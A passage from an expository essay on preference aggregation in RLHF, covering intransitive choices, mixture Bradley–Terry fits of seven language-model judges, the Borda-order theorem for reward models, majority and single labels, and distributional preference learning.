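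Pairwise choices can also fail to reveal that someone uses several orderings. Someone who ranks X–Y–Z half the time and Z–Y–X the other half picks each option 50% of the time in every pair, just as if she were indifferent. So would someone who used all six possible orderings equally often. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on preferences, reports more generally that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In the example, a few complete rankings would show whether the person uses two orderings or six.

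Some data rule out a mixture of consistent orderings. An ordering can agree with at most two of the judgements "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X", so in any mixture the probabilities of the three judgements add to at most 2. In the example they add to exactly 2. If someone made each judgement 80% of the time, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of consistent orderings could produce. Psychologists call this limit the triangle inequality and use it to test for transitivity.

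Asking all three questions in one sitting also helps. If the person keeps the same ordering throughout each sitting, no sitting will contain a cycle. If the same percentages came from three independent choices, about a third of the sittings would contain one, because (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Datasets that pool single comparisons made by different people at different times can't be used for this check.

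### Seven language models and a crowd

The most direct attempt to separate noise from multiple orderings uses language models as the judges. Language models are much easier to study than people because they will answer the same question repeatedly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave four tasks to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with the larger population, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The moral dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's views on what self-driving cars should do in a crash.

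Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The models compared every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels, so that a bias toward the first option or the letter A would not be mistaken for a preference about the items.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single ordering could explain the answers. For each set of three items, they calculated how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and averaged the results. In the three-ordering example, the shortfall for X, Y and Z is 1/3. To estimate how much shortfall would arise by chance, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in Borda score grows, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. It stayed larger when they looked at one wording and one order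 at a time.

For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when it had to choose between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the results. Their conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports, because a Borda score only approximates an item's hidden score, and does so most closely when the hidden scores are close together. With so many answers, even tiny departures from that model also become statistically significant. Qwen 3.6 35B's excess shortfall on city populations was about 0.02 percentage points, whereas OLMo 3 7B's on moral dilemmas was about 9 percentage points.

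Next they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores. For every comparison, the mixture selects ordering k with probability π_k. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α_k, to allow for arbitrary choices, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(X over Y) = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_kX − θ_kY)))]

Here θ_kX is X's score in ordering k. The effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k), summarizes how many orderings matter. It is 3 for three equally common orderings and 1 for a single ordering. People's answers to the moral dilemmas split into three orderings with weights π_k of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6.

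| Judge | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
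| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The asterisks mark four fits that failed the usual checks for convergence, so those figures are unreliable.

The largest human ordering resembles that of Gemma 4 31B, which favours saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second favours doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the third is unrelated to Gemma's. These look like different moral outlooks, but the judgements come from a crowd, and the mixture assigns orderings to comparisons, not to people. It therefore can't distinguish a minority who always protect high-status individuals from a crowd who sometimes do, so the 2.57 is not an estimate of how many values one person holds.

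Multiple orderings also appeared in the factual tasks, where they can't reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the pluralism of values they see in the moral task. The distinction is sensible, but it comes from knowing that city sizes have right answers and can't be drawn from the mixture model alone. Some of the orderings in the moral data might also be structured confusion, for instance if some participants misread the same kind of dilemma in the same way.

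Several orderings don't explain all the intransitivity either. Gemma 4 31B clearly failed the single-ordering test on moral dilemmas, with an excess shortfall of about 3 percentage points, but fitting the mixture gave only one ordering. The same is true of the other seven entries of 1.00 in the table. Something else must be producing those violations, possibly correlated errors, which Chawla and colleagues say their method can't separate from multiple orderings.

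The highest figures, 4.89 and 4.86, also need caution because they are close to five, the most orderings the mixture allows. On simulated data with a known answer, the method recovered up to three orderings well. It did worse with five, and it failed when there were many similar orderings or when coin tosses dominated. Similar orderings are probably common in ethics, since people with different moral views still agree about most cases.

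A more flexible model will always fit the data better, so a fairer test is whether it predicts answers that weren't used to fit it. Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture matched or beat the single-ordering models in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. They attribute the small gains to these two tasks having close to one ordering. But their table shows clearly more than one ordering on jokes for five of the seven models, so there isn't much evidence that the extra orderings for jokes are real.

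### Do individual people have circular preferences?

Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether contradictory judgements are noise or express more than one value. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) reported that people's choices are consistently and predictably intransitive under certain conditions. He explained this by how people compare options that differ on several attributes.

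In one such strategy, the lexicographic semiorder, a person chooses by the most important attribute unless the options are nearly equal on it, in which case she chooses by the next most important. For example, a job seeker might take the better-paid job unless the difference in pay is less than $3,000, in which case she takes the one with the shorter commute.

| Job | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
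| X | $60,000 | 10 minutes |
| Y | $62,000 | 30 minutes |
| Z | $64,000 | 50 minutes |

A person prefers option X to Y and Y to Z because of the commute, but Z to X because of the money. She makes the same choices every time, so neither noise nor a change of mood can explain the cycle. She has two values, and her rule for combining them produces the contradiction.

It is less clear how often people choose like this. Tversky's participants chose between specially constructed gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) point out in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that his statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true ordering, and pooling several consistent orderings can create a cycle that nobody has. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered his data along with later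 results and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was still lacking. They think such a claim needs evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt", since most major theories of decision-making assume transitivity. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity was likewise not decisive. Birnbaum (2010) tested the semiorder models directly and found that few people's choices between gambles were compatible with any of them.

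The best evidence that contradictory judgements are not just noise comes from gambles that work like Efron's dice. Given four such gambles, someone who always picks the one more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox of this kind. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preferences, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice. So some people do have circular preferences, at least over options designed to produce them, which is consistent with the low rates of cycles in ordinary surveys.

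People sometimes change their minds about what is rational or what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some reversed their own assessment when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. A later survey experiment found that changing the order of the questions could change how people assessed their own values.

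A participant who changes her mind after hearing an argument may have corrected a mistake, and her second answer would then deserve more weight. When answers change with the order of the questions, there is no such reason to trust one answer over the other. If question order only adds noise, an analyst can vary the order and average the answers. But one order may bring fairness to mind and another loyalty, and then each answer may reflect something the person cares about.

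### When averaging is the wrong repair

Averaging contradictory answers makes sense when they are noisy estimates of one value, because independent errors tend to cancel out, but it needs a separate justification when the answers express different values. For example, 700 is a reasonable compromise between Leech's two conflicting ratios if both were rough guesses at the same quantity. If he was thinking of a work's practical use in one case and its intellectual influence in the other, 700 isn't an estimate of either quantity.

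Suppose a reviewer scores three invented projects by both standards:

| Project | Rigour | Usefulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Q | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| R | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The average puts R first, although R is not the best project by either standard. The scores alone don't determine how to weigh the two standards. There may be good reasons to choose R, for example if a project has to be both reasonably sound and reasonably useful to be worth anything. But a fund for fundamental research would choose P, and a fund for urgent practical problems would choose Q. The reviewer might also say that no amount of usefulness makes up for a rigour score of 1, which would rule out Q but not decide between P and R.

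A weighted average raises the same problem. The natural weights are the ones in a fitted mixture, but those measure how often a standard governed somebody's answers, not how important it is. People who rarely think about animal welfare when choosing dinner may still believe that it should determine what they eat. The weights can also depend on which questions are asked. A survey with more questions about practical problems would bring out the reviewer's concern for usefulness more often, without any change in her values.

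Averaging also hides disagreement that users of the ranking may need to know about. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings on the moral dilemmas, although some of their component orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar overall rankings but shared some components. A single answer from one of these models may come from an ordering that the overall ranking hides.

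Developers therefore have to decide which contradictions are errors before choosing how to resolve them. They might hope an AI system could learn to tell which are errors by observing people closely enough.

### Different preferences behind the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't settle it. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and infers what they want. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R, which records what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. Her behaviour π is the result:

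p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. It's like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

Take an annotator who always picks the longer of two answers. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She picks what she wants |
| Accurate answers | She mistakes length for accuracy |
| Short answers | She always picks what she wants least |
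| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed rule, "pick the longer one" |

All four explanations predict the same choices, including choices between answers she hasn't seen yet. But a system that tried to satisfy her would write long answers under the first explanation, accurate ones under the second and short ones under the third, and it could write anything under the fourth.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More data won't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also cite an earlier result on how much value a system could lose by not knowing the reward function. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

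Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. Any complete explanation has to generate the person's behaviour. Once a program does that, a few more lines turn it into an explanation in which she wants exactly what she does, wants the opposite, or wants nothing. These three are therefore always close to the shortest possible. The sensible explanation needs much more detail, including which influences count as biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how large this effect was for each person and why it was stronger for chocolate than for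 wine.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might be one that describes people's real motives and habits. The three odd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists could "explain" the universe with a list of everything that ever happens and laws that do nothing, but hardly anybody thinks this undermines the preference for simple theories in physics.

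The comparison with physics has limits. Simplicity can help a system predict what people will do, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny that. But to learn values, the system must also divide the causes of behaviour into aims it should serve and mistakes it should correct, which it doesn't need to do for prediction. One of their results also holds even if the sensible explanation is the shortest. Reversing both what a person wants and how she chooses leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore gives at most a slight reason to reject the reversed version, which may even be shorter in some programming languages.

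One objection is that people work out each other's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong normative assumption that whatever people pick more often is better. This reasonably excludes the possibility that people's choices are the reverse of their values, but it also excludes the possibility that an annotator wants accuracy and is misled by length. A developer who suspects such a bias needs information from outside the comparisons, such as an independent check of the answers' accuracy. Asking the annotator whether she endorses her preference for long answers may also help, but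 her reply is another judgement that could depend on how the developer words the question.

### Ranking only where choices agree

Economists face the same problem when they try to say what makes an inconsistent consumer better off. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a criterion that ranks option X above option Y if the consumer never chooses Y when X is available. If she sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y when both are available, the criterion doesn't rank them. As *Behavioral Welfare Economics* explains, this criterion follows the consumer's choices directly, without assumptions about her underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

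Under weak assumptions, the resulting ranking never contains a cycle. Suppose X ranked above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, and the person had to choose one of the three. She couldn't choose Y because X is available, Z because Y is available, or X because Z is available. So at least one of the three rankings must be wrong.

In pairs, the job seeker chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Suppose she takes Z for the salary when she sees all three jobs together. She never chooses X when Z is available, so Z ranks above X. She never chooses Y when X is available, so X ranks above Y. But she has chosen both Y and Z when the other was available, so the criterion doesn't rank those two. The criterion removes the cycle without overruling any of her choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs. When a person's choices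 are fully consistent, the criterion gives the same answers as standard welfare economics.

The drawback is that the criterion can leave a lot unranked. The person with three equally common orderings sometimes chooses each of X, Y and Z over each of the others, so the criterion ranks none of them above another. Or suppose that one person alternates between the rankings A–C–B and B–A–C, which belonged to two groups of people in an earlier example. She always prefers A to C, so A ranks above C. But she sometimes puts B first and sometimes last, so B has no place in the ranking. A system that followed the criterion would not choose C when A is available, but it would need some other way to choose between A and B.

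Random errors make this much worse. If someone chooses X over Y 99 times and then picks Y once because she misread the question, the criterion no longer ranks them. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the one stray answer as noise. If that model were literally true, every option would have some chance of winning every comparison, so with enough repetitions Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would rank nothing. They say the criterion is open to principled refinements. For example, an analyst could first discard choices that people made while misinformed or distracted. That would restore many of the rankings, but the analyst would again have to decide which choices were mistakes.

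A reward model that gives each option a single score can't represent an incomplete ranking of this kind. Giving unranked options equal scores doesn't work. In the last example, B is unranked against both A and C, so all three would have the same score, but A ranks above C. One alternative is to keep a separate score for each ordering and rank one option above another only when it scores higher in every ordering. With A–C–B and B–A–C, that puts A above C and leaves B unranked against both.

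## What ranking does a standard reward model learn when people disagree?

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which under ideal conditions ranks outcomes by their Borda scores. They rarely choose a rule for combining people's conflicting preferences into a single order, so the training method determines it.

### From many people's choices to one score

After each comparison, the developer keeps the prompt, the answer that won and the answer that lost, but usually not the annotator's identity. Once many people's choices are in one file, all it contains about answers X and Y is how often somebody picked X. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write this pooled share as the average of the n annotators' individual chances of picking X:

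p(X over Y) = [P₁(X over Y) + P₂(X over Y) + … + Pₙ(X over Y)] / n

The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with a small added component that outputs a score. Training adjusts the scores to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Write d for the gap r(X) − r(Y) and σ for the logistic function, so that σ(d) is the share the model predicts for X. The loss for this pair is

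−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

which is smallest when σ(d) equals p. If X and Y were the only outcomes, the model would learn the pooled share exactly. With three or more outcomes it often can't, because the X–Z gap has to equal the X–Y gap plus the Y–Z gap. Training then settles on the scores with the smallest total loss.

The developer next trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal result given by Halpern and colleagues, each answer's new probability is its original probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

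### Why the scores follow the Borda order

By the theorem about Borda scores, one outcome's fitted score is higher than another's if and only if its Borda score is also higher, provided three conditions hold. First, the developer knows the true share p for every pair, which in practice would take unlimited data. Second, both outcomes in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool. Third, training can raise or lower each outcome's score without changing any other outcome's score.

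The proof is short. The slope of a pair's loss, as the gap d grows, is σ(d) − p. At the best fit, a small change to one outcome's score can't reduce the total loss, so the slopes for that outcome must add up to zero. If every pair is equally common, this means that for each outcome X,

Σ σ(r(X) − r(Y)) = Σ p(X over Y)

where both sums run over all the other outcomes Y. The right-hand side, divided by the number of opponents, is X's Borda score. The left-hand side is the total the model predicts. So the fitted model gets every outcome's total wins right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

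Suppose X has a higher fitted score than Y. The model gives X a better chance than Y against any third outcome, and more than a 50% chance against Y. X's predicted total is therefore higher than Y's. Since the predicted totals equal the real ones, X also has the higher Borda score. Outcomes with equal fitted scores likewise have equal Borda scores, so both scores rank the outcomes in the same order.

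In the late 1920s, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the equation in the middle of this proof to calculate tournament results. Bradley and Terry found the same model independently in 1952 (*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, 2023). Halpern and colleagues trace the equation through several later papers, all of which assumed that the data followed the Bradley–Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) stated the theorem in close to its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their contribution was to ask what the fitted scores mean when the model is false because the annotators want different things.

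The best fit has finite scores only if a chain of wins leads from any outcome to any other. If one outcome never loses, the training loss keeps falling as that outcome's score rises, so there is no best score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique best fit, and the theorem still holds.

### Fitting the five-person example

Two of the five people from the earlier example rank A over C over B, and three rank B over A over C. A wins 7 comparisons, B wins 6 and C wins 2. C never beats A, but C sometimes beats B and B sometimes beats A, so the wins connect all three outcomes and a finite fit exists.

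Zermelo's own algorithm can find it. Each outcome has a strength, which is e raised to the power of its score, and all strengths start at 1. In each round, the new strength of X is

X's total wins ÷ Σ [comparisons between X and Y ÷ (strength of X + strength of Y)]

After the first round, A's strength is 7 ÷ (5/2 + 5/2) = 1.4, B's is 1.2 and C's is 0.4. Further rounds spread the strengths out until their ratio settles at 4.69 to 3.46 to 1. Taking logarithms gives scores of about 1.55 for A, 1.24 for B and 0 for C. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), the algorithm reaches the best fit from any starting point if the wins connect all the outcomes, though it can be slow.

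| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

The model matches all three totals but mispredicts all three pairs, and it picks the wrong winner between A and B. All five people prefer A to C, and the model can only account for this by giving A a high score, which also raises A's predicted chance of being preferred to B. More data from the same population would not reduce the error, because these are already the population's exact shares.

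Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the prediction on a small language model. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them, and then trained Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, to maximize the reward. The trained model named A almost every time. The task had only three one-word answers, so the result confirms the theorem in a simple case but is little evidence about ordinary conversation.

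The result also depends on β, the strength of the final training step. If the original language model produces A and B equally often, training with a β of 1 makes A about 1.4 times as likely as B, and a β of 10 makes it more than 20 times as likely. If the original model strongly favoured B, a small β would leave B ahead, because training adjusts the probabilities the model started with.

It's debatable whether A is a bad answer. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable outcomes over those with narrow majority support and strong opposition. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Borda ranks X above Y if everybody prefers X, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes, but it doesn't guarantee this if only a majority does. A developer might accept that tradeoff, but probably few who train on the Bradley–Terry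 loss have considered it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that training can implement the Borda rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral.

### Majority labels and single labels

Developers can change the rule before training starts by simplifying the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only the majority label for each pair and discard the size of the majority as noise. In the five-person example, the 3-to-2 split for B over A becomes a plain win for B, as does the split for B over C. A keeps its win over C.

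The theorem still applies, but now to the processed data, where B ranks first with two wins, A second with one and C last with none. Ranking outcomes by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule. The people, the model and the loss are the same as before, so the order of A and B reversed only because of a step that looks like data cleaning.

The Copeland rule avoids overruling the majority in this example, but it treats a 3-to-2 split the same as a unanimous vote. It also doesn't resolve cycles, since each outcome in a three-way cycle wins one contest.

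Majority labels require several people to judge the same pair, which costs more than asking one person, but one may be enough. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it violates majority rule in theory. They found that the conflict disappears under conditions they call mild. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of the result, if a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

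In the five-person example, the ranking depends on what "a single evaluator" means. If each row of the dataset comes from one randomly chosen person, but the same pair appears in many rows, the pooled shares are still close to 40%, 100% and 60%, and A still comes first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues generated their data this way, and their model chose A.

Suppose instead that each pair has only one label in the whole dataset. Every recorded share is then 0% or 100%, as it is with majority labels, so an outcome that wins all its recorded comparisons comes first. But the recorded "majority" is now one person. A always beats C, while B has a 60% chance of beating A and a 60% chance of beating C:

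| A against B | B against C | Chance | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins | B wins | 36% | B |
| A wins | B wins | 24% | A |
| A wins | C wins | 16% | A |
| B wins | C wins | 24% | Three-way tie |

A comes first 40% of the time and B only 36%, even though three out of five people like B best. With single labels, the ranking agrees with whoever happened to answer, so it can differ from what most of the population prefers.

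Real datasets of chatbot answers probably fall between these cases. They cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs, so many pairs have one label or none. But a reward model tends to give similar answers similar scores, which pools the labels that different people gave to similar pairs.

### Fitting each person first

If a developer records who made each choice, they can fit a separate model to each person and then combine the models. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in 2018 for the Moral Machine's data on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analyse it in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). The method describes each outcome of a crash by a list of attributes, which might include the number and ages of the people who die. Each participant has a weight for each attribute, and an outcome's score is found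 by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding the results. The method infers each participant's weights from their choices, averages the weights over all participants, and uses the averages to score the outcomes in new dilemmas.

Fitting a model to each person and then averaging the weights is the same as averaging everyone's utilities, because each person's score for an outcome is a weighted sum. Pooling the comparisons instead ranks outcomes by Borda score, which Siththaranjan and colleagues prove is the average, over people, of the outcome's percentile in each person's own range of utilities.

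For the five people, the two procedures agree if everyone's utilities are evenly spaced. Giving each person's first choice 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0 produces averages of 1.4 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.4 for C, the same order as pooling. But if the three people who favour B think A is barely better than C and give it 0.1 points instead of 1, A's average falls to 0.86 and B comes first. Rankings don't record how strong a preference is, so they can't show which spacing is right.

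Feffer and colleagues wanted to know how averaging treats a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, each with identical members. Every list of weights is an arrow of length one, and the angle between the two groups' arrows measures how much they disagree. At 90 degrees, for example, they disagree about half of all pairs of outcomes. The average arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority that makes up 30% of the population, this works out as follows:

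| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins less as the disagreement grows. When the two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel, and what remains points roughly in the larger group's direction. Feffer and colleagues find the same pattern for minorities of other sizes. The minority still does better than it would if the majority decided every pair, because then it would win nothing.

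Pooling the comparisons may not help the minority either. If outcomes have three attributes and are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, each person's utilities are spread evenly between their lowest and highest. Averaging percentiles then gives the same result as averaging utilities, so a pooled reward model with free scores would rank the outcomes exactly as averaging utilities does, and the minority would win the shares in the table.

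These figures assume that people answer honestly, but under both procedures people can gain by answering dishonestly. If the 30% minority is at 90 degrees to the majority, the majority can report weights tilted about 25 degrees further away from the minority's, so that the average exactly matches what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find such a report. Therefore, if the two groups settle on fixed reports that neither would gain by changing, the majority wins every dispute. In their model, each group can act as a bloc and state its weights directly, which is much easier than coordinating thousands of separate answers to questions about crashes.

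Exaggeration works on the Borda rule, so it also works on pooled comparisons. In the five-person example, the three people who favour B could pretend to prefer C to A. A's total would then fall from 7 wins to 4 and C's would rise from 2 to 5, so B, still with 6, would come first.

One alternative is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Feffer and colleagues note that even the theorists who introduced such random methods found them unattractive. Feffer and colleagues also discuss methods based on medians, which are harder to manipulate than averages.

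### Hidden context

Disagreement between annotators is one case of a wider problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, if the developer discards it, and the instructions, if some annotators were asked to judge accuracy and others politeness. The day of the week or a passing error of judgement can also be hidden context. The theorem applies to all of these, so standard training uses the Borda rule to combine judgements made by different people, under different criteria and in different moods.

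If the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every outcome, the Borda order matches the order of the average utilities. The two orders can differ when the context affects some outcomes more than others, as it does with B, which some people rank first and others rank last.

Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, is designed to detect this. It estimates a spread of possible scores for each outcome, not just one. In the simpler version, each outcome has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the model predicts

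P(X preferred to Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(s_X² + s_Y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most probable. In the other version, the model spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores, which allows distributions with two peaks. In both versions the spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it doesn't shrink to nothing as more comparisons come in.

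The simpler version can match the five-person data almost perfectly. To do so, it gives A and C hardly any spread, with A just ahead of C, and gives B a wide spread and a mean about a quarter of a standard deviation above theirs. B's wide spread correctly marks it as the contested outcome. A developer who ranks by the mean would put B first, while a cautious one who ranks by the tenth percentile would put it last. The method has more adjustable numbers here than there are shares to match, so the close fit isn't evidence for it. The formula also draws the two outcomes' scores independently, although the same person judges both.

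Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data where they knew the answer. The outcomes were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an outcome's utility was its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss determined whether the utility was twice the number or zero. The average utility therefore always equaled the number, so 1 was the best outcome on average.

The Borda scores are very different. An outcome just below 0.8 always beats smaller outcomes and beats larger ones half the time, so its Borda score is about 0.9. The outcome 1 is worth nothing half the time, so its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as that of the outcome 0.45. The standard reward model closely followed the Borda scores, as the theorem predicts. Distributional preference learning gave a wide spread to the outcomes above 0.8, which are the only ones the coin toss affected.

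The more realistic test used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one half of it, annotators chose the more helpful and honest of two chatbot answers. In the other half, they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves together isn't told which criterion the annotators were using, so the criterion is hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured its effect with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outcomes themselves:

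r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within outcomes)

A lower r² means that hidden context has more influence.

| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², list of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was clearly lower when the criteria were mixed, but a single value would be hard to interpret. An r² of 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version of the method and from a single criterion in the other. The experimenters could recognize a low value because they also had the two halves separately, but a developer who doesn't suspect that the labels are mixed would have nothing to compare it with. Looking at individual outcomes may be more useful, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading those with the widest spread.

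### Keeping the disagreement

These results date from 2023, and researchers have since moved from identifying the hidden rule to replacing it. One approach keeps a single score but changes the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), cited by Dong and colleagues, show that reweighting the comparisons can make a Bradley–Terry reward model respect both unanimous preferences and pairwise majorities.

Other approaches use several reward models instead of a single score. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then train a reward model for each group. A method from 2025 searches for a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the pooled shares, without sorting annotators into groups. For the five people, two reward models reproduce all three shares exactly, one with the order A–C–B and a weight of 40%, the other with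 B–A–C and a weight of 60%. Because everybody prefers A to C, no other mixture of consistent rankings fits these shares. Usually, though, more than one mixture fits the pooled shares.

A set of reward models preserves more information than a spread of scores. The spread shows that people disagree about B, while the two orders also show that those who rank B last prefer C to it. The developer still has to decide how the system should use this information. The system could show users both answers, give each answer in proportion to its weight, or find out which order fits a particular user. Personalized reward models develop the last option furthest, estimating each user's preferences from a handful of choices. The risk of personalization is that people will mostly get answers that confirm what they already think.

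*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the proposed links between training methods and voting rules still rest on preprints and aren't settled practice. It also warns that a model trained on pooled labels from contractors who don't represent the public follows an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences. If the five people were unrepresentative and most of the public ranked C first, applying the Borda or Copeland rule to the five rankings wouldn't reveal the public's preference.

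## Can the ranking change although nobody's preferences have?

A developer decides which outcomes to include, which pairs people compare, and what kind of function turns the comparisons into scores. Any of these decisions can change which outcome ranks first, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

### Adding a near-duplicate

Suppose someone adds B′ to the five-person example. B′ is almost identical to B, and all five people rank it just below B. From best to worst, two people now rank the options A, C, B, B′, and the other three rank them B, B′, A, C.

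| Outcome | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Wins against C | Total wins | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | – | 5 | 3 | 11 | 0.73 |
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0.60 |
| B′ | 3 | 0 | – | 3 | 6 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 0.27 |

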